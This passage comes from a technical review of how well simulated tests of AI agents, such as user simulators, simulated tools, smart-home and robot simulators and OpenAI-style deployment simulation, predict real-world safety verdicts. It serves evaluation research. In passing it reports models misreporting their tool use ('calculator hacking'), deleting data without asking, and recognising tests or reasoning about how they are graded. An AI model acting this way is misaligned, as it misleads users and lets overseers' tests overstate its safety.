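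The remaining disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only their titles. The judge marked the agent as safe because it had never opened the sensitive parts. The human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent hadn't faced the risk. Many criteria can go untested in this way. In the first round, Korea's runs of the weakest agent left 82% of the safety criteria untested, so its safety score of about 60% came from the other 18%.

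The two environments also gave different results. On the Singapore-designed scenarios, one agent completed 58.3% of its runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's environment but only 35.0% in Korea's. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 100. But this was the largest of six gaps, and the others were under five percentage points. Nearly all of the difference was in correctness. The agent was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and 59 of 60 in Korea's, so a verdict based only on safety would probably have been the same.

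### Automated inspection

Reading every task and transcript by hand is slow, and people can miss mistakes that look obvious afterwards. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which uses language models instead. A model receives a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and description of the environment, then looks for contradictions between them.

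BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Nine outside experts had helped review the tasks. In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another. In another, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader searched for drug names. Any agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

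Those 12 cases don't show how many faults BenchGuard misses, because BenchGuard helped to find them. A second test, on 50 biology tasks, is more informative because experts had independently corrected 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of these problems, but the best single model found only 13. The whole audit cost under $15.

The five models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so people still had to sort real faults from false alarms. Some findings were useful even though they matched no expert correction. For example, all five models noticed something the experts had missed, which was that one reference solution silently dropped two samples.

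BenchGuard would not help with many of the tests in the earlier sections. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversations and agents that take irreversible real-world actions, such as making purchases or sending email. A model could still read a user simulator's instructions and look for contradictions, but the instructions don't determine what the simulated user will say.

### Correct but unrealistic

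A simulator can pass all of these checks and still be a poor model of reality. The international exercise used an imitation of the search tool on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The imitation didn't support common GitHub search commands, such as "user:" followed by a name, but agents kept using them. If the specification for the imitation had never mentioned those commands, the tool could have matched its specification perfectly and still made capable agents look incompetent.

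Inspectors who know the real system can spot some of these differences. Singapore and Korea based their imitation tools on widely used real ones and replaced obviously fake names and addresses. But inspectors find only the differences they think to look for, and many are matters of degree. The repaired ComtradeBench scores an agent's records exactly, but its designers chose how often the imitation service fails and how many duplicates it returns. Claude Fable 5's score of 0.974 is accurate for that service, but even a closer reading of the benchmark's code can't show how the model would do with a real service that fails in other ways.

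## Comparisons of simulated verdicts with people and physical devices

Checking whether a simulator's verdicts hold in reality requires running the same agent on the same tasks in both settings and comparing the results. Few groups do this, because it takes paid participants or real hardware. Even the real-world tests are usually partly staged, with participants playing customers or patients and a dummy serving as the pedestrian on a test track. The participants still choose their own words, though, and the machines are subject to real physics.

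### One agent with simulated and real customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave retail tasks from τ-bench to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person read a customer's instructions and then chatted with the agent. The agent was always GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. GPT-4o completed 45.2% of the tasks with US participants.

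We can't compare that number with τ-bench's usual scores, because the team chose the tasks by difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gave each task a simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They then took three tasks from each level, so the simulated average over the 18 tasks is 50% by design.

To compare people with the simulation, the team calculated a calibration error:

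calibration error = Σ *w_i* · |*h_i* − *s_i*|

Here *s_i* is the simulated success rate at level *i*, *h_i* is the success rate with people, and *w_i* is the share of people's attempts at that level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The two average success rates differ by only 4.8 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with the simulated customer, but it completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

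### How much of the error comes from the sorting

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even with a perfect simulator. Five runs are a small sample, so some tasks with no successes were merely unlucky and will tend to do better on a new set of runs, whether the customers are simulated or real. Likewise, some tasks with five successes were lucky and will tend to do worse.

We can estimate the effect of regression to the mean. Suppose each task has the same true success rate with people as with the simulated customer, and these rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (*k* + 1)/7. For tasks with no successes, this rate is 14%, so regression to the mean explains nearly half of the 30.8% success rate with people. For tasks with three successes, it is 57%, so regression explains only about 3 of the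 21 percentage points in the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

But each level has only three tasks, and at the 60% level their true success rate could easily be ten points above or below the rate in their five runs. With about 150 attempts by US participants at each level, a perfect simulator would have an average calibration error of about 11 points, and an error of 15 or more about one time in ten. If the agent nearly always or nearly never completes more of the tasks, the average falls to about 9 points, and the chance of an error of 15 or more falls to about one in fifty. So the sorting and the small number of tasks could account for more than half of the 15.1 points.

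One of the team's own experiments supports this. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level, which they took as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt. But under the same assumptions as before, rerunning the tasks with no change would move 10 or 11 of them. Sorting the tasks using one set of simulated runs and measuring the simulated success rates on a fresh set would fix the problem.

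The sorting can't explain differences between groups of people, because everyone drew tasks at random from the same 18. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the pass mark were 45%, it would pass with the first group and fail with the second. The gap remained after the team adjusted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it was nearly 19 percentage points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range.

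The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, speakers of African American Vernacular English. A perfect simulator would get an error close to the first group's, so the second group gives stronger evidence that the simulated customer is poorly calibrated. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

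Simulated customers can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who caused each failure. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people happened because the person misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would have little reason to teach the agent to handle such mistakes.

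### Thirty-one simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* avoids most of the sorting problem. It rates each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so a few lucky runs with one simulator have little effect on the rating. It also measures how much people differ from one another. Three separate groups of people worked through all 165 tasks, and the calibration error between people was 8.1 points. Readers need that figure to tell how much of a simulator's error is noise.

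The 31 simulators' errors range from 8.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 33.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a median of 12.3. A typical simulator is about four points worse at predicting people's results than other people are. The errors tend to favor the agent, which was built on GPT-5.2. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score, up to 77.8%. If the agent had needed 70% to pass, the simulators that gave the highest scores would have produced a false clearance.

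The simulated customers also write differently from people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Nearly half of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's. The study combines measures of behaviour, outcomes and feedback into a likeness score out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

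Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 for likeness, even though its calibration error was as low as the error between people. Among 31 simulators, one could match people's results by luck or because its mistakes cancelled out. A tester who needs a verdict about outcomes therefore has to check the outcomes directly. Making a simulator more lifelike may not reduce its calibration error. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

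The grader is another source of disagreement. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader scored as failures. The grader may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer can be happy with a refund that the rules forbid. Safety verdicts therefore have to come from someone who knows the rules.

All the participants lived in the United States and followed a script instead of solving their own problems. The team also kept only the conversations that a language model judged well acted. This filter may have removed some of the careless or confused behaviour that real customers show, so the true gap could be wider.

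### Simulated patients

The gap was larger in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some had help from one of three chatbots that are now dated (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 conversations.

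| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

With a pass mark of 50% on either measure, the chatbots would pass with simulated patients and fail with people. People who used their usual source, usually a search engine or a trusted website, named relevant conditions more often than people who used a chatbot. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

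The simulated patients also varied too little. Ten simulated patients were used for each of the 30 combinations of ten scenarios and three chatbots. In 26 combinations, all ten patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The 300 conversations therefore contain little more information than 30 would.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether the simulated patients could at least identify the scenarios that people would find hard. If they did so perfectly, a line fitted to people's scores against simulated scores would have a slope of 1. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios would be hard. The slopes are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but even the upper ends of their intervals are well below 1.

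The team closely read transcripts of 30 of the conversations with people. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer.

### Lights that were still on

Physical devices allow a cleaner comparison, because a tester can send the same command to the simulator and the device. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same list of smart-light commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home where a camera monitored the lights. The main trials used fixed commands instead of a live agent, so they tested only the simulator.

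The team asked four questions about each of 240 trials. The simulator returned a pass on all four every time.

| Question about the real light | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Had the state updated when the command returned? | 240 |
| Did the software report the right state at the chosen moment? | 20 |
| Did the camera see the right state at the chosen moment? | 42 |
| Was the light in the right state once it had settled? | 0 |

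All 42 late responses occurred when a light was being switched off and the check came within a quarter of a second. Every light eventually responded correctly, so whether the simulator was right depends on what the tester wants to know. A brief delay in a lamp going dark is harmless, but the same delay could matter if an agent checks a heater immediately and then acts on the assumption that it is off.

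Zhan and colleagues define two quantities for comparisons of this kind. If *V_sim* and *V_real* are the verdicts on the same trial, then

verdict agreement = P(*V_sim* = *V_real*)

false clearance risk = P(*V_real* = fail | *V_sim* = pass)

For what the camera saw at the chosen moment, the false clearance risk was 42/240 (17.5%) and agreement was 82.5%. For the settled state, the risk was zero and agreement was 100%. Zero failures in 240 independent trials would still be consistent with a true risk of up to about 1.5%, and repeated trials with the same lights are not fully independent.

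Both formulas leave out trials without a clear verdict, so Zhan and colleagues count those separately. Otherwise a tester could improve the measured agreement by discarding difficult trials. Evidence from the camera counted only after a check that it could distinguish on from off, and changing daylight caused it to fail that check in some sessions. An existing ladder of evidence for world models, described in a later section, ranks this kind of matched comparison highest.

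### Predicting the false clearances

A developer can't film every device in every home, so Zhan and colleagues tried to predict which simulated passes would fail. They sorted earlier trials into classes according to what was being checked, whether the light was going on or off, and which chain of devices was involved. If *k* of the *n* simulated passes in a class failed in reality, the estimated risk for that class is

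*r* = (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

The added half keeps the estimate above zero when no failures have occurred. For example, a class with no failures in 20 trials gets an estimated risk of about 2.4%. The team then froze this risk profile and tested it on a chain they had never measured in hardware, in which opening or closing a door switched a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

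They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better. They ran three sessions in natural light and later eight more with curtains to control the light.

| Forecast | First three sessions | Next eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every simulated pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
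| Simple baseline | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Per-device lookup | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The simple baseline uses one failure rate for each chain and checking time, and ignores what is being checked. The risk profile beat it in all eleven sessions. However, six of the last eight sessions had identical outcomes in all twelve trials, so together they are closer to one confirmation than six. The team also designed the second round knowing the results of the first.

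The per-device lookup, which records how long each device usually takes to respond, beat the risk profile in seven of the last eight sessions. For a single home with stable conditions, the lookup would therefore be the better choice. The profile may be more useful when conditions change, as the first three sessions suggest, but its lead over the lookup in those sessions was too uncertain to confirm this.

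Checking with another simulator didn't help. The team replayed 160 of the trials in S5-HES, which works in steps of a tenth of a second and so couldn't produce a verdict on the 40 trials with the fastest checks. On the other 120, its verdicts all matched SimuHome's, including the wrong ones. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because 40 trials had no S5-HES verdict.

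The evidence for the forecasts comes from 132 trials in one home with one chain of devices. Zhan and colleagues repeated the basic comparison in 200 more trials in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in what the software reported or in the settled states. The relays that switched the lamps at both sites reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it, but some reports in the second home came 50 to 500 milliseconds ahead of the device. The cameras couldn't reliably measure delays of less than a second, so it is unknown whether those lights were late too. The 17.5% rate therefore applies to particular lights at particular moments, and other homes could have a very different rate.

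### A car and a dummy pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the stop lasted. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

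The team took seven cases to a test track with a real car and a dummy, and ran them 23 times in total.

| Simulated verdict | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

More than half of the runs the simulator marked as unsafe were also unsafe on the track, so it was good at finding cases worth testing. Its passes are harder to interpret. One of the 15 runs it passed was unsafe on the track, which gives an estimated false clearance risk of 6.7%, but the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 32%, even assuming the runs were independent.

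Small risks among the passes also matter because passes are so common that most of the real failures could be in cases the simulator had cleared. If 6.7% of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes failed on the track, there would be about 85 failures, compared with about 16 if five-eighths of the roughly 26 simulated fails were real. The true number among the passes is probably lower than 85, because the team deliberately chose some cases that were only just safe and the one failure was among those.

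The track results also varied a lot. In five runs of one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Comparing one real run with one simulated run therefore can't show whether a simulator is right, because each is only a single sample. Some of the variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day. The car's software was from 2019, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

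### Ranking robots and judging one

Robotics has far more comparisons of this kind, and many suggest that simulators rank systems in much the same order as real tests do. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores with results from 752 real tasks in which robots picked things up, and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlation for opening and closing things was also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of the field, reports a correlation of 0.989 for the learned simulator RoboWorld across eight control programs.

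A simulator can produce a good ranking even when its success rates are far off, as with the Veo simulator. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested four learned control programs and one language-model agent on a cheap robot arm and in a simulated copy of it. *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) made similar comparisons with simulators reconstructed from real scenes. The figures for *SimFoundry* come from two tasks, stacking dishes and putting away a marker pen.

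| Simulator | Order of the programs | Simulated success compared with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Same for all five | 9 to 31 points too high |
| *DREAM* | Largely preserved | 7 to 14 points too low, with one exception |
| *SimFoundry* | No pair reversed | 32 to 66 points too low |

In *SimFoundry*, two programs, π0 and π0.5, stacked the dishes in every real trial, but in simulation π0 succeeded only 34% of the time and π0.5 only 64%. A safety test that required 60% success in simulation would have wrongly failed π0 and passed π0.5. The measure of rank violations is still zero for this task, the best possible score, because it ignores simulated differences between programs that perform equally well in reality.

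Hickok's errors range from 9 to 31 points, so a tester couldn't correct for the simulator by moving the limit by a fixed amount. If a new program scored 80% in that simulator and its error fell in the same range, it might succeed anywhere from 49% to 71% of the time in reality, so a tester with a limit of 60% couldn't reach a verdict from that score.

A simulator's rankings can also be wrong. Hickok cites a study that retested SIMPLER, a simulator known for good rankings, along with two other simulators, using five programs and 1,115 real trials. SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one, so agreement in one setup is not enough to trust the same simulator in another. Rankings from real trials are also uncertain. Hickok's language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials and the learned program it uses for grasping in 24 of 45, a difference about as large as its standard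 error.

A strong correlation is easier to achieve when the programs differ widely in ability. A simulator needs little accuracy to separate a program that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* limits its conclusion to cases where one program does substantially better than another in simulation.

A simulator can also match reality well overall but be badly wrong on a particular task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.74. Yet a robot that put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials never did so in simulation. When its first attempt failed in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the robot couldn't handle the new shape. On another task, the robot succeeded in 80% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones, but the way it succeeded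 in simulation differed from the way it succeeded in reality.

These robot studies measure task success, and none of them shows how well a simulator predicts the rate of unsafe actions. That rate may be harder to predict, because unsafe actions are usually rarer and often depend on unusual events that the simulator's designers didn't think to include.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

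A tester who has a biased simulator and a small budget for real trials doesn't have to choose between them. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few real results to correct many predicted ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. The tester draws situations at random from those the agent will meet in use, and runs *n* of them both in the simulator and in reality. The tester also runs *N* further situations in the simulator only. The estimate of the real rate is

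estimate = (average of the *N* simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated results over the *n* pairs)

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average bias. The uncertainty of the estimate comes from both terms:

variance ≈ Var(simulated) / *N* + Var(real − simulated) / *n*

When *N* is large, the first part almost disappears. The second part is small if the simulator is right about most individual situations, or wrong by a similar amount each time.

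Suppose a hypothetical agent may be unsafe in at most 5% of runs. It is unsafe in 400 of 10,000 simulated runs, or 4%. The tester also runs 500 situations both in simulation and in reality. The agent is unsafe in both versions of 18 situations, only in reality in 16, and only in simulation in 2. In these pairs, the simulated rate is 20/500, or 4%, and the real rate is 34/500, or 6.8%. The rectifier is the difference between them, 2.8 points. Adding it to the 4% from the 10,000 simulated runs gives a combined estimate of 6.8%, which is above the limit.

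Real and simulated results differ in 18 of the 500 pairs, so the variance of the difference is 18/500 − 0.028², or about 0.035. This gives the combined estimate a standard error of about 0.86 points, compared with 1.13 points for the 500 real runs alone.

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval | Compared with the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs alone | 4.0% | 3.6–4.4% | Below |
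| 500 real runs alone | 6.8% | 4.6–9.0% | On both sides |
| Combined | 6.8% | 5.1–8.5% | Above |
| Combined, but simulator unsafe in the wrong situations | 6.8% | 4.0–9.6% | On both sides |

From the simulated runs alone, a tester would confidently but wrongly conclude that the agent passes. The real runs alone are inconclusive, an outcome discussed in a later section. The two sets of runs together show that the agent fails. The combined interval is as narrow as one from about 850 real runs, so the simulator has saved the tester roughly 350 real runs.

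In the last row, the simulator gets the overall rate equally wrong but also misidentifies the dangerous situations. Suppose the agent is unsafe in both simulation and reality in one situation, only in reality in 33, and only in simulation in 19. The totals are still 20 in simulation and 34 in reality, but the simulated results add noise, making the interval wider than if the tester had ignored them.

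With plenty of simulated runs, the method helps only when real minus simulated results vary less than the real results do. This is the same as requiring

correlation > ½ · SD(simulated) / SD(real)

where SD is the standard deviation and the correlation is between simulated and real results in the same situations. In the example, the correlation has to be above 0.39. It is 0.67 in the favourable case and about zero in the unfavourable one. This correlation across situations is different from the correlation across programs in the robot rankings, and a simulator can have a high value of one and a low value of the other.

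Badithela and colleagues found the same dependence with a real robot arm, using 60 paired trials at a time. Combining the data reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation was 0.72, by more than 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was −0.05. In one test they went up to 50,000 simulated runs, but nearly all the benefit had come by 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty was in the 60 pairs.

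A simulator that returns the same result every time can't help reduce the variance of real results. SimuHome marked every light trial as a pass, so subtracting its verdicts from the real ones would leave the variance unchanged. Simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's, so they would probably have been little use for estimating how often people name a relevant condition.

The intervals in the example use a large-sample approximation, which can make them too narrow when unsafe runs are very rare. Badithela and colleagues use a more cautious method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials. Its guarantee requires the paired situations to be a random sample of those that matter, and their own experiment met this condition only approximately. They treated about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as representative of everything the robot might pick up, and took the extra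 simulated objects from a separate library. Similarly, if a company paired its simulated customers only with people who had volunteered for a trial, its interval would describe only volunteers.

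## Forecasts from simulation checked after release

Correcting a simulator with paired trials requires real runs of the agent, and an unreleased model has had none with the public. Its developer can instead use a simulation to forecast how often the model will misbehave, then release it and compare the forecast with what happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) is the fullest test of this method.

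### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, needs no simulated users. It reuses real conversations with an earlier model and replaces one reply in each:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep everything up to each message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
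4. Count each known kind with a fixed grader. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team tracked 20 categories, from harassment and sexual content to lying about tools, with GPT-5 as the grader. The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was fixed before anyone saw the outcome; the team reconstructed the others afterwards. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

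Replacing a single reply can't show how the user would have responded to the new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

It is easier to forecast whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so a bias that affects both largely cancels out. For example, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 56.0, but that error matters less if the simulation of GPT-5.4 is also too low.

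Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's older method uses difficult conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and it covers only some of the categories. On the 13 large changes that both methods cover, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the older method 7 times (54%). The simulation was right in every case the older method got right, and in five others. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where its conversations drew no bad replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change.

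But nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more, so a tester needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a change that large. A tester can estimate this roughly from the published figures for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. The simulation predicted a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

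### Predicting the rate itself

Judging whether an agent is safe requires an estimate of how often it will misbehave, as well as whether that rate will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 pairs of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

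As with the robot rankings, the correlation makes the simulation look more accurate than it is, because the rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 (saying in its reasoning that it was being evaluated) to 322 per 100,000 (fabricating facts). For that model, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

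The team tested the forecasts against that no-change assumption with a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed count improbable:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of bad replies among *N* real ones, and lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than a forecast of "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p-value 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The result for those 11 categories partly follows from how they were selected, since a "no change" forecast must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 wherever the rate changed that much.

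The history of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulator and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found a copying error that had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and a second mistake that had weakened the older method.

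| Stage | Better than no change? | Better than the older method? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The team says the final comparison with the older method should not count as confirmatory, despite its p-value.

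### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

To find out where such errors come from, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

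real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / forecast)

The first factor compares two rates for the same model and the same mix of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulator's environment. The second factor compares two simulations in the same environment, so it isolates the effect of using openings from an older model. The two effects can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

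The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since fixed. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask. A developer can also measure the error from the environment before a release by simulating a model already in use.

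The mix of conversations still matters. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### How far below the limit a forecast must be

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. If the real rate can be up to *k* times higher or lower than the forecast *f*, and the limit is *c*, the rule for a verdict is:

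- pass if *f* ≤ *c*/*k*
- fail if *f* > *kc*
- inconclusive otherwise

With a limit of 20 per 100,000, a forecast has to be 10 or lower to pass if errors can be twofold, and 4 or lower if they can be fivefold. Suppose a tester had applied that limit to all 20 of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. (OpenAI did not set such a limit.)

| Margin | Passes | Fails | Inconclusive | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
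| None | 12 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Twofold | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fivefold | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The margin removes most of the wrong verdicts but leaves many categories undecided. The remaining false clearance is calculator hacking. A 21-fold margin would have caught it, but a forecast would then have to be 0.95 per 100,000 or lower to pass, and none of the 20 forecasts was that low.

The largest errors were also underestimates. The real rate was more than twice the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories, while no forecast was more than 1.5 times the real rate. A tester who expected the same pattern again could require a forecast to be well below the acceptable rate for a pass but only slightly above it for a fail, though 20 categories from one release are weak evidence that the pattern will recur.

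Testers need to allow separately for chance, because even if a simulation of 100,000 replies contains no bad ones, the rate in the simulator could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. With a fivefold margin, a sample of that size can't support a pass at any limit below 15 per 100,000.

### Simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Nobody can rebuild all of that exactly, and testing on live systems is too dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses, as ToolEmu did, but gave it far more to work from:

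- the record of the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to online services

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If we assume the judge recognized some fakes with certainty and guessed at the rest, it recognized about 77% of them without the aids and 1% with them.

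A simulation can look real and still produce the wrong rates, as the simulated customers showed, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. In the replays, the model misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

The simulated tools have been less convincing since then. OpenAI reports that a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook simulated sessions of the same model for real ones 42% of the time. By the same reasoning, that judge spotted about 16% of the simulated ones. The judge was a newer model, so the simulator may not have become worse.

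That simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. The simulation correctly forecast the direction of the change for an agent with tools, although OpenAI gives no figures for how closely the results matched.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The system card was published the day Astra was released, so it could not compare the forecast with public use.

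### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, since the openings contain no invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another looked for metagaming (any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen).

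| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The detector seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

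The detector shows whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks it directly, while the monitors show whether it mentions the possibility of a test as it works. Neither reveals recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

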